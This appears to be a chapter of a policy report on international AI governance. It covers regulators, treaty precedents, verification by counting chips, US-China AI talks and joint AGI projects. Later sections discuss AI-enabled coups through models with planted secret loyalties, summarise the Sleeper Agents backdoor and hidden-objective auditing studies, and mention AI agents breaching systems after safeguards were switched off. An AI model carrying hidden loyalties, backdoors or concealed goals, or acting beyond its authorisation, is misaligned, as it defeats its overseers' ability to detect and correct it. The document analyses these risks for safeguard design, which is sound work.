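A national regulator has power only within its own country. The strongest American regulator described so far could hold back Claude or ChatGPT, but it could not stop the Chinese company Alibaba from training the next version of Qwen.

A country has some influence over foreign developers, because they may need its customers or its chips. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals from the Institute for Law & AI, lists this influence as an alternative to founding a new institution. One example is the "Brussels Effect", in which companies follow EU rules everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper to maintain than two. But a developer that mainly serves its own government's armed forces does not need foreign customers.

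A national regulator can also do little to reassure a rival government. If CAISI, the American testing centre, reported that every American developer had slowed down, Chinese officials would have little reason to believe it. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts China's access to advanced chips. In the assurance game described earlier, each side must be at least two-thirds confident that the other is pacing, and a rival government's word is unlikely to give it that confidence.

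A national regulator also can't stop AI development from moving to the country with the weakest rules. In November 2026 President Trump announced penalties for American companies that try to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Penalties might keep American companies at home, but a foreign developer could still set up wherever it liked.

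*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) adds that national rules may fail to protect even the country that makes them, because AI products and the effects of accidents cross borders.

### Advice, standards and limits

*International AI Institutions* sorts 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating regulation, enforcing standards or restrictions, responding to emergencies, joint research, and sharing benefits. Ho and colleagues group eight functions into four possible organisations. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what scientists agree on, and an Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A third organisation would do safety research, and a fourth would give more countries access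 to advanced AI.

Governments give up little by accepting scientific advice, but they could lose a military advantage by accepting a limit on AI development. The precedents reflect this difference.

The usual model for scientific advice is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. Hundreds of scientists assess the published evidence for the panel, which does no research of its own and has no power to tell countries what to do. Governments approve the summary line by line.

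Each round of IPCC assessment takes about six or seven years, which would be far too slow for AI. *International AI Institutions* also cites a critic who points out that almost two decades of international scientific assessments preceded the IPCC. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a faster body for AI, a panel of 40 experts who report every year. If the panel persuaded both Washington and Beijing that racing to develop AI was likely to end in disaster, each would have more reason to expect the other to slow down. But the panel would need evidence about the newest models. Unlike climate scientists, who can study the atmosphere themselves, it would depend on AI companies, which hold most of this evidence and do not have to share it.

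The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which grew out of a 1944 convention, is a good precedent for AI standards. Its member states agree on safety standards, and each state certifies its own airlines and aircraft. ICAO audits how well the states do this. It cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline, though other countries can refuse flights from a state that falls short. Countries with airlines want to avoid this, so the system works with very little central power.

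An AI version of the aviation system could audit national regulators, and its members could shut out models from countries that failed the audit. This would be harder to enforce than in aviation, because officials can turn away an aircraft that tries to land, but people can download a model or use it over the internet. A government can also use a model in its armed forces without exporting it. Ho and colleagues also expect an AI standards organisation to struggle to keep up with the technology and to persuade countries to join.

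The Montreal Protocol of 1987 went further by requiring its members to cut production of chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Members also agreed to stop trading in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. Richer members later paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. Each country reports its own figures, but scientists can check the total by measuring the chemicals in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

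The Montreal Protocol worked very well, but it addressed an easier problem. Manufacturers soon found substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, so countries lost little by complying, whereas a country that slows its AI development might lose an industry or a war. An agreement on AI would also need inspectors, because foreign scientists can't detect secret training by measuring the air, as they can with emissions of those chemicals.

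### An atomic energy agency for AI

The best-known proposal for international inspection came from an AI developer, OpenAI. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, which they defined as AI dramatically more capable than even AGI.

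An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, set security requirements, and restrict how widely developers deployed their systems. It would not regulate smaller projects, and each country would still decide what an AI may say. Companies could first adopt some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then implement them.

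The three also suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year, with the new organisation backing the agreement. They made this pacing proposal more than three years before Amodei's essay. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea of an IAEA for AI, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

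The real IAEA has much less power than OpenAI's version would. Founded in 1957, it promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the agency verify the declaration. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, and leave cameras running between visits. They aim to detect quickly if 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, goes missing.

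Routine inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency are mostly limited to sites that a country has declared. Iraq exploited this in the 1980s by running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a complex that inspectors regularly visited. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency drew up an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors into more places, sometimes at two hours' notice. Countries can choose whether to accept it.

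Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot force their way into a building, seize material or punish anyone. If a country refuses to cooperate, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, expelled the inspectors in 2002, and tested a bomb in 2006. Still, the agency's measurements in 1992 had suggested that North Korea's nuclear declaration was false, which gave other governments years of warning.

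The comparison with AI is weakest on which countries inspectors would visit. The 1968 treaty let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, and these countries accept IAEA inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. The other members accepted much more thorough checks, partly in return for help with nuclear power. In AI, the countries that most need inspecting are the United States and China, and a similar bargain would exempt both. The authority OpenAI proposed would therefore need a kind of access to great powers that the IAEA has never had.

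Nuclear material is also easier to track than AI models, which are computer files and, unlike plutonium, can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors therefore could not control AI by counting models, and most proposals would have them count chips instead.

### The Baruch Plan

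Governments considered a much stronger nuclear body before settling for the IAEA. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, presented a plan to the United Nations through the financier Bernard Baruch. Under the plan, an international Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mining onward, and would license and inspect the rest.

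This would have made inspection simpler. If no country may run its own enrichment plant, an inspector can prove a violation just by finding one, without working out what it is for. Violators would have faced swift punishment, which no member of the Security Council could have vetoed.

The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs before inspections began. It also refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

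Perhaps no plan would have succeeded, since Stalin had already ordered an urgent programme to build a bomb. But the American terms made refusal easy to justify, because they would have stopped Soviet work while the United States still had its lead.

An AI treaty could fail for the same reason. Suppose American developers have 5 million advanced chips and Chinese developers have 1 million. If a treaty lets each side add 20% a year, the United States will always have five times as many chips, and China has good reason to refuse. If the treaty instead limits each side to 1 million, the Americans have to switch off four fifths of their chips. OpenAI suggested limiting yearly growth in capability rather than in chips, but that would also tend to preserve the leader's advantage.

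The country that is behind would probably want something in return for accepting such a limit. One of Ho and colleagues' more speculative ideas is that shared access to frontier AI could encourage countries to join. The leading country might consider sharing access almost as bad as losing its lead.

### Counting chips and electricity

Treaty verification means checking that states are keeping their agreements with each other. OpenAI suggested tracking computing power and energy use, because large training runs need a lot of both.

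Suppose a treaty bans training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ operations or more, and a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. One chip then performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so finishing the smallest banned run in that time takes about 160,000 chips. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the run draws about 225 megawatts, roughly the average use of 190,000 American homes. Satellite images could show a site of this size, with its power lines and cooling equipment, but not what the chips were doing.

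A government could make the run less conspicuous by taking longer. A 360-day run needs only 40,000 chips and 56 megawatts. The government could instead divide the 90-day run among ten sites, each using 16,000 chips and 22.5 megawatts. These would look like ordinary data centres, although slow connections between them would waste some of the computing power.

Supporters of verification reply that inspectors should count chips instead of looking for buildings. TSMC in Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips, so a treaty could require a register that tracks each chip from the factory. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and has secretly moved 160,000 of them. If inspectors ask to see 20 chips chosen at random from the register, they have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.84²⁰) of finding that at least one is missing.

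A register would not include chips that a country had smuggled in beforehand or made in secret. This weakness will grow as China makes more of its own chips. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they were allowed to buy because they were trying to build their own, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He thought they were probably many years behind.

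Inspectors also need to know how a country uses its registered chips, because chips that answer customers' questions one week can train a model the next. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check this, including security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. A government that wanted to cheat might have to defeat several of these at once. But Baker and colleagues caution that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

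More efficient training methods are harder for the treaty to deal with. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If better methods accounted for the whole decline, a model that now needs 160,000 chips would need 16,000 in two years and 1,600 in four. Those 1,600 chips would draw just over 2 megawatts. The treaty could lower its threshold to match, but inspectors would then have to watch many more sites, including some at universities and ordinary companies.

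*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a very low starting threshold, with a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It was written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. They would also monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 leading chips of recent years. Sixteen chips at the speed assumed above would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster below the monitoring limit could not break the ban quickly. The agreement would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This would slow the efficiency gains, but inspectors would find a research ban much harder to check than a number of chips.

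Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training run by adding reinforcement learning, connecting it to better tools or giving it longer to work on each problem. A treaty could count the computing power they use for reinforcement learning as part of training. Giving a model longer to work is harder to limit, because the extra work runs on the same computers that serve customers. To enforce a limit, inspectors would have to examine how developers and armed forces use their models, and governments would be very reluctant to let them see so many secrets.

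For the next few years, counting chips could probably expose a large secret training run if both countries admitted inspectors. It would do much less to limit gradual improvements that need little hardware.

### Talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have been discussing much more modest measures than inspections. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Xi and Trump agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed this in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors".

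Teams from China and the United States held talks on AI in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At a summit in Washington a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November. China's foreign ministry also gave November as the date of the next round, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The ministry said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it.

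The warning channel is probably the most useful of these measures. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Australia has already reported such an incident, saying that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

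The Hugging Face attack shows why Triolo's first requirement matters. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to discover that its own agents were responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, American officials could have spent that week honestly denying any involvement. By 17 November 2026, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

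Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The day after the meeting, in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but KJZZ reported no details of their content or timing. He had told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal limits. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, 2026).

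The official Chinese account is more cautious. 杨 and 王 (2026), writing for the state news agency Xinhua in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), reported that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. They did not mention guardrails or any limit on development.

Bessent later said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar noted that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would check compliance.

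It is unclear whether the round of talks promised for November took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI themselves, but the account by 杨 and 王 does not mention a separate session of the dialogue. Bessent expected an exchange of testing methods, which would need specialists from both sides, not just a conversation between presidents. The two leaders were due to have another chance to talk in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

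Chinese officials say they support AI safety, but they may not accept a slower pace of development. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, states that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes technological monopolies, unilateral coercion, and exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development. These principles are compatible with a limit that applies equally to every country, but they give China grounds to reject an agreement that democracies negotiate before asking it to join, such as the one in Amodei's plan.

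China's more immediate complaint is about chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. American officials can reply that the restrictions protect a lead the United States needs for its security. But the United States will struggle to convince China that counting chips is only a safety measure while it is also trying to cut off China's access to them.

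The American government also opposes binding international rules. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but added that "we have to watch it". According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

In September 2026, 21 countries and the European Union issued a joint statement on AI, and the UN Security Council held a briefing on the subject, but neither created binding limits. The Security Council would also have trouble enforcing a limit on the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, because each can veto its resolutions.

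### One central body or several overlapping ones

The Carnegie paper, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, observes that the search for a single institution had faded less than a year after OpenAI's proposal. It predicts a "regime complex" instead, a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. Climate policy already works this way, through treaties, the IPCC, several funds, and smaller groups of countries, cities and companies.

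The paper's reasons are similar to those Brookings gives for a network, but it adds that governments can start with non-binding agreements instead of treaties, which take years to negotiate. It also gives more attention to rivalry between states. A government that dislikes one institution can turn to a friendlier one or set up a competitor. The paper cites cyberspace as a warning of how badly disagreement between major powers can fragment governance.

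AI standards could easily split in the same way. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, while American companies are planning their own standards authority. If the two bodies approved different tests, China and the United States could each claim to meet international standards without satisfying the other.

A second warning channel might help if the first failed. But overlapping bodies would struggle to enforce a limit on computing power, because a country could move its chips somewhere the limit did not apply. An enforceable limit would need one set of rules and one count covering every large stock of advanced chips.

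Coordination between governments requires only the few places that own most of the chips, or that make them or the equipment used to produce them: the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, along with any country that hosts very large data centres. It does not require a world government or a body with universal membership. Including Taiwan would be difficult because China does not accept it as a state that can sign a treaty, so Taiwanese manufacturers might have to take part through contracts.

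A small verification body with one task therefore seems more promising than an authority with all the powers that OpenAI listed. The United States and China could begin by exchanging chip counts through it, then add inspections once both sides trusted the figures. Other institutions could provide scientific advice and safety standards. *International AI Institutions* cautions that even a body this limited may be difficult to set up, since states increasingly prefer to adapt existing institutions rather than create new ones, and the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements to treaties.

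A gradual approach also takes time. Eleven years passed between the Baruch Plan and the founding of the IAEA. If the computing needed to train a given model kept falling tenfold every two years for that long, which is far from certain, a model that now needs 160,000 chips could be trained on one. Governments would have to start counting chips within the next few years for the count to be much use.

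## Building advanced AI in a joint project

In a joint project, several companies or states would build advanced AI through one organisation. This would remove the rivalry between members, who would have little reason to cut corners to beat each other because they would all own the same model. Under a treaty on computing power, members remain rivals and each could gain by cheating, so the treaty needs inspectors.

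The race model by Armstrong et al. provides the simplest argument for merging projects. In the model, the chance of disaster falls to zero when there is only one team, because a team without rivals has no reason to trade safety for speed. This result assumes that a team taking every precaution never fails, which nobody can guarantee for real AI. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) points out that a merged project would also be able to pause at a critical level of capability while its safety staff test more safeguards.

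However, merging could make the danger arrive sooner. If four equal developers pooled their chips, they could immediately start a training run four times as large as any of them could manage alone. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative plan from a research group in Oxford, calls for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to give the project a lead that would let it go slowly later. This is a gamble, because the project's managers might not use the lead for safety once they had it.

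### Outsiders, factions and a single point of failure

A joint project restrains only its members. Intelsat, an international organisation, built the first global system of communications satellites, but the Soviet Union set up its own network, Intersputnik, to compete with it. Bostrom notes that a joint AI project would not prevent competitors either. Governments would also have to ban frontier development outside the project, so they would still need inspectors.

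People inside a joint project can work against each other. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller wanted to work on a hydrogen bomb and declined to lead calculations needed for the plutonium bomb. British scientists took over part of the work, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, was passing secrets to the Soviet Union. An AI project that drew its staff from several companies and countries would probably have worse divisions, since each member would want to be well placed if the project broke up.

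A single project has no rival developers to catch its mistakes. Staff who share the same methods could all miss the same flaw, and every frontier model would then have it. Thieves would also need to break into only one organisation.

### Four designs

Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. CERN's convention requires it to make its results generally available and forbids work for military purposes. These rules suit physics because results such as a measurement of the Higgs boson are hard to misuse, but anyone who obtained a dangerous AI model could use it. CERN's yearly budget is also under $2 billion, a small fraction of what Anthropic alone pays for computing in a year.

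Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a much more closed design in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would support it collectively, enforce a moratorium on everyone else, and share the benefits fairly among themselves. Companies could still build narrow AI for particular tasks. This is the only one of the four designs that includes a plan for outsiders, but Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside the hardest question, which is whether a moratorium is politically feasible.

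The third model is Intelsat, which was closer to a business. The fourth is the Manhattan Project, in which the US government built the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1945 for about $2 billion. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme for AGI.

| Design | Owners | Votes | Funding | Security | Who may use the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Member states | One per state | Contributions based on national income | Low, since research is open | Anyone |
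| Multinational consortium | Member states | Shared among members | Member states | Very high | Members share the benefits, and nobody else may build advanced AI |
| Intelsat in 1964 | States, or telecoms bodies that they chose | Weighted by expected use, with extra support needed for major decisions | Members' investments and charges for use | Moderate; launch technology stayed secret | Members, and other countries that connected to the system |
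| Manhattan Project | One government | None | Taxpayers | Military secrecy | That government |

A national project would end the race between a country's own companies, but it would probably intensify the race with other countries. It would also offer allies little protection. Britain merged its bomb research into the Manhattan Project under a 1943 agreement, which also barred either country from using the bomb against a third without the other's consent. In 1946 Congress passed a law that cut off nearly all cooperation, and Britain had to build its own bomb. An ally that joined an American AI project would want more than a promise, and might ask for a copy of the model or a way to stop the computers.

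### How Intelsat divided its votes

In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to set up a global satellite system with other countries, although the US government could have built one alone. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US government wanted a victory over the Soviet Union in the space race and influence in developing countries, and imposing a system would have undermined both. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised their technology was not good enough.

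Comsat managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. Members paid for the initial system, at an estimated cost of $200 million, in proportion to their quotas, which also set their votes. Expected telephone traffic determined the quotas. Comsat held 61% for the United States, so it owed about $122 million, and Britain's 8.4% came to $16.8 million. (Forethought puts the American share at 60.1%. But newcomers could reduce the founders' combined share by up to 17%, which would have taken 60.1% down to 49.9%, below the guaranteed minimum of 50.5% that Forethought also reports. A share of 61% would have fallen to 50.6%.)

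A simple majority decided routine matters, so Comsat could outvote all the other members combined. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists fourteen matters that needed wider support, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite. For these, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 points.

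Suppose Comsat wanted to give a company a contract to build satellites for the initial system. It needed 73.5 votes:

- Comsat alone had 61, which was not enough.
- With Canada, Australia and Japan, which had 8.5 between them, it reached 69.5 and still fell short.
- With Britain as well, it had 77.9 and could approve the contract.
- All the other members together had 39, so they could never approve a contract that Comsat opposed.

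If the members had not agreed after sixty days, the required margin fell to 8.5 points, and 69.5 votes were just enough. The European members could therefore delay the contract for two months, but could not block it if the other three allies supported it. The lower margin did not apply to every major decision. For example, a united Europe could block the United States indefinitely on the price users paid.

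Forethought reports that, in practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The votes still mattered, because everyone knew what would happen if talks failed. The arrangement heavily favoured the United States. Abbott Washburn, an American who took part in later negotiations over Intelsat, told the COMSAT History Project that the early organisation was "very much a creature of the United States".

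### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's 2026 plan adapts this model to AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to chip production. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join later. The project would hire one or more existing developers to build AGI, and members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project.

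The United States would own 52%, the other founders would share 15%, and 10% would be reserved for countries that followed the rules. Companies and other countries could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the support of two thirds of the founders.

The first of these two conditions may not constrain the United States. If companies bought the whole 23%, at most 77 points of voting shares would remain, and a two-thirds majority would take at most 51.3 points. The United States could meet that alone, so its allies' influence would depend entirely on the second condition, under which it would need the support of five of the eight other founders. A version of Intelsat's rule, which measures support beyond the largest member's own votes, would protect the allies better.

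America's allies had little to bargain with when they negotiated over satellites in 1964. They would have more in negotiations over AI, because American developers depend on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. This is encouraging, but it could also make negotiations slower, since allies could hold out for better terms.

Intelsat is weakest as a precedent on military use. Armed forces built separate satellite systems for their secret communications, so Intelsat could carry telephone calls and television. Military and civilian uses of AI are harder to separate, since a frontier model that can find flaws in software is useful to both a bank and an army. Even Intelsat had difficulty getting some technical information because of American export controls on military technology. Forethought thinks an AI version is still feasible with a small membership, but a smaller membership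 would leave out more of the powerful countries.

### Bostrom's case for ordinary companies

Bostrom thinks it may be better not to invent a new form at all. In his open global investment model, one or more ordinary companies would develop AGI under the law of their host country. He gives five conditions:

- People and institutions around the world can buy shares.
- Legal and practical protections make it hard for a government to seize the company.
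- The company has stronger internal oversight than usual.
- The host government sets rules for responsible AI development.
- Governments add international agreements as far as these are desirable and feasible.

He gives three main reasons. Courts, investors and governments already understand property rights, which may hold up better under pressure than rules written specially for AGI. Wide ownership would give powerful people in many countries a personal reason to protect the company, and rival states could share in the profits instead of trying to sabotage it. The approach is also much closer to how companies already develop AI, so it could begin without a treaty or huge government spending.

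Bostrom also argues that wide shareholding would be fairer than a national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If a national project belonged equally to all Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. This difference is small, and it concerns ownership rather than control. Bostrom suggests share classes with, for illustration, 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If a company issued 900 million, 90 million and 1 million shares in these classes respectively, holders of the third class would own 0.1% of the company but have 36% of the votes. Anthropic's listing likewise spread ownership much more widely than control.

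Critics also doubt that a host government would keep its promise not to seize a company that had become essential to national security. Bostrom would put some data centres abroad and give several foreign governments cryptographic keys, so that the computers would shut down if too few of those governments kept sending approval. These measures could deter a seizure, but the host government would have to allow them in advance, and every extra site gives thieves another target.

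Another objection is that owning a share does not give an investor access to the AI. The United States could let Chinese investors collect dividends while forbidding the company to sell its best AI to China. Bostrom accepts that rival states would then continue their own projects, but he expects them to feel less urgency than if they had no stake. Others object that the arrangement would reward founders and early investors with enormous fortunes for joining a dangerous race. Governments could tax those fortunes heavily, but a tax high enough to remove them would amount to the confiscation that Bostrom wants to rule out.

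Bostrom's model is a better way to share the ownership of AI than to slow its development. Its main weakness is that several ordinary companies would still race each other. Bostrom does not say whether one company or several would be better. He explains that a government could stop the race by licensing a single company, blocking its competitors and waiving antitrust law. But a government willing to go that far could probably also found a joint project, and the single company would be just as dangerous if somebody misused it.

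### How insiders could seize power

A successful joint project would control AI that nobody else could match. Its leaders, or the government that hosted it, might then use that AI to take power.

Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to seize control of the country and ordered forces to Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove the protection that this need for cooperation provides. It describes three dangers, which could occur together.

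The first is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader. As AI replaces officials, soldiers and technicians, a head of government could insist that the systems obey his orders. If he gave an illegal order, fewer people would be left to refuse it.

The second is a secret loyalty. A few people with access to training could make a model serve them secretly while behaving normally in every test. The model could then help train its successors and pass the loyalty on. Once governments and armed forces relied on these systems, the plotters could activate the hidden loyalties together.

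The third is exclusive access to the most capable models. Before a model is released, a small group could set a very large number of copies to work on strategy, hacking, propaganda or weapons design. The rest of the world would not have equally capable AI to help it notice what the group was doing or defend itself.

Merging projects makes exclusive access to advanced AI more likely, because no rival has a similar model. Secrecy adds to the risk of a coup. Only a handful of members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, and Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until after President Roosevelt's death, as Bostrom notes. The same secrecy in a modern project might prevent theft by foreign spies, but it would also keep most of the people who could stop a coup from seeing it coming.

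### Testing the safeguards

Supporters of joint projects would divide control between countries. Under Forethought's plan, each of the nine founding countries would hold part of the encrypted model, and six would have to agree to decrypt it. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all nine countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

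This would make a secret seizure much harder, but it has two weaknesses. First, the project has to decrypt the model to use it, so a host government could send troops to the computers running it and disconnect the switches. The allies would at least know what had happened, and could shut down the data centres on their own territory. Second, a leader could use a switch for selfish reasons. If each of the nine leaders could shut down the project alone and had a 2% chance each year of doing so selfishly, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be about 17%. It would be safer to require several countries to agree, as in Bostrom's system of keys.

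The project could also build safeguards into the AI itself. It could train the AI to refuse to help with a coup, and Forethought would forbid making it loyal to any single person or country. The AI's refusal would work at machine speed and restore a check like the Soviet soldiers' refusal in 1991. But anyone able to retrain the model could remove these safeguards. Developers also sometimes switch off safeguards for testing, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack, so the project would need strict limits on who could run a version without them.

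Hidden loyalties may survive ordinary safety training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, and in some cases it taught the models to hide it better. The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment does not show how easily a real plotter could do the same without colleagues noticing.

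Outside auditors could look for such loyalties if they had enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), four teams investigated a model with a concealed goal. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. Auditors of a joint project would therefore need to see how it trained its models. They would also need to answer to someone outside the project. If there is only one project and its leaders shut auditors out, the auditors have nowhere else to work.

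The remaining safeguard is to keep several projects. If one developer's leaders attempted a coup, the others could use comparable models to detect it and help governments resist. This is a powerful check because it does not rely on the plotters' own organisation, but it brings back the race. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, three teams with the maximum enmity of 1 have a 67% chance of disaster, which falls to zero if enmity drops to one third. Sharing profits between the projects would reduce the risk, because a developer that came second would lose less money. But developers that share most of their profits may also be less eager to expose each other.

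A few projects that outsiders can inspect therefore seem safer than one, at least until someone shows that dividing control of a single project works under pressure. The case for a single project would be much stronger if even a brief lead for a careless developer could be disastrous. Governments could begin by merging safety research, since sharing it gives nobody exclusive control of a powerful model.

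### Sharing the gains

Whoever builds AGI could become extremely rich, and people who expect to get nothing have more reason to race to build it themselves or to resist its development. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, proposes that companies promise to give away part of any enormous future profits for the benefit of humanity. Signing such a contract today would have a low expected cost for a company, because it would probably never earn enough to have to pay.

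The payments rise with the company's annual profits as a share of the world's total economic output. Under the paper's illustrative scale, a company pays:

- nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output;
- 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%;
- 20% on the part between 1% and 10%;
- 50% on anything above 10%.

Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company makes a profit of $3 trillion. It pays nothing on the first $120 billion. It pays 1% of the next $1.08 trillion, which is $10.8 billion, and 20% of the remaining $1.8 trillion, which is $360 billion. The total is $370.8 billion, or about 12% of its profit. Divided equally among 8.2 billion people, this comes to roughly $45 each.

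Forethought's joint project would share its gains with countries that follow the rules by reserving 10% of its equity for them, half divided equally between countries and half by population. If the project paid out $3 trillion in profits and 190 countries qualified, each would receive about $790 million plus $18 for every inhabitant. A country of 10 million people would get about $97 per person, and India about $19. The equal payments would help persuade small countries to join, but India and China, whose cooperation matters more, would gain relatively little per person.

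Neither scheme would do much to slow a race between leading developers. A developer in second place would get almost nothing from a payment spread across the whole world. The winner would have to promise its closest rivals a substantial share to change their behaviour, and such a promise is harder to defend as charity and may raise antitrust problems.

Both schemes also depend on how the winner calculates its profits. A company that spent all its income on new data centres could report little profit and owe nothing for years. O'Keefe and his co-authors intend the clause to be a binding contract, so a court could examine the accounts and order payment. This would work against an ordinary company, but one that had become powerful enough could ignore the order.

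## Founding a new body in time and keeping its rules changeable

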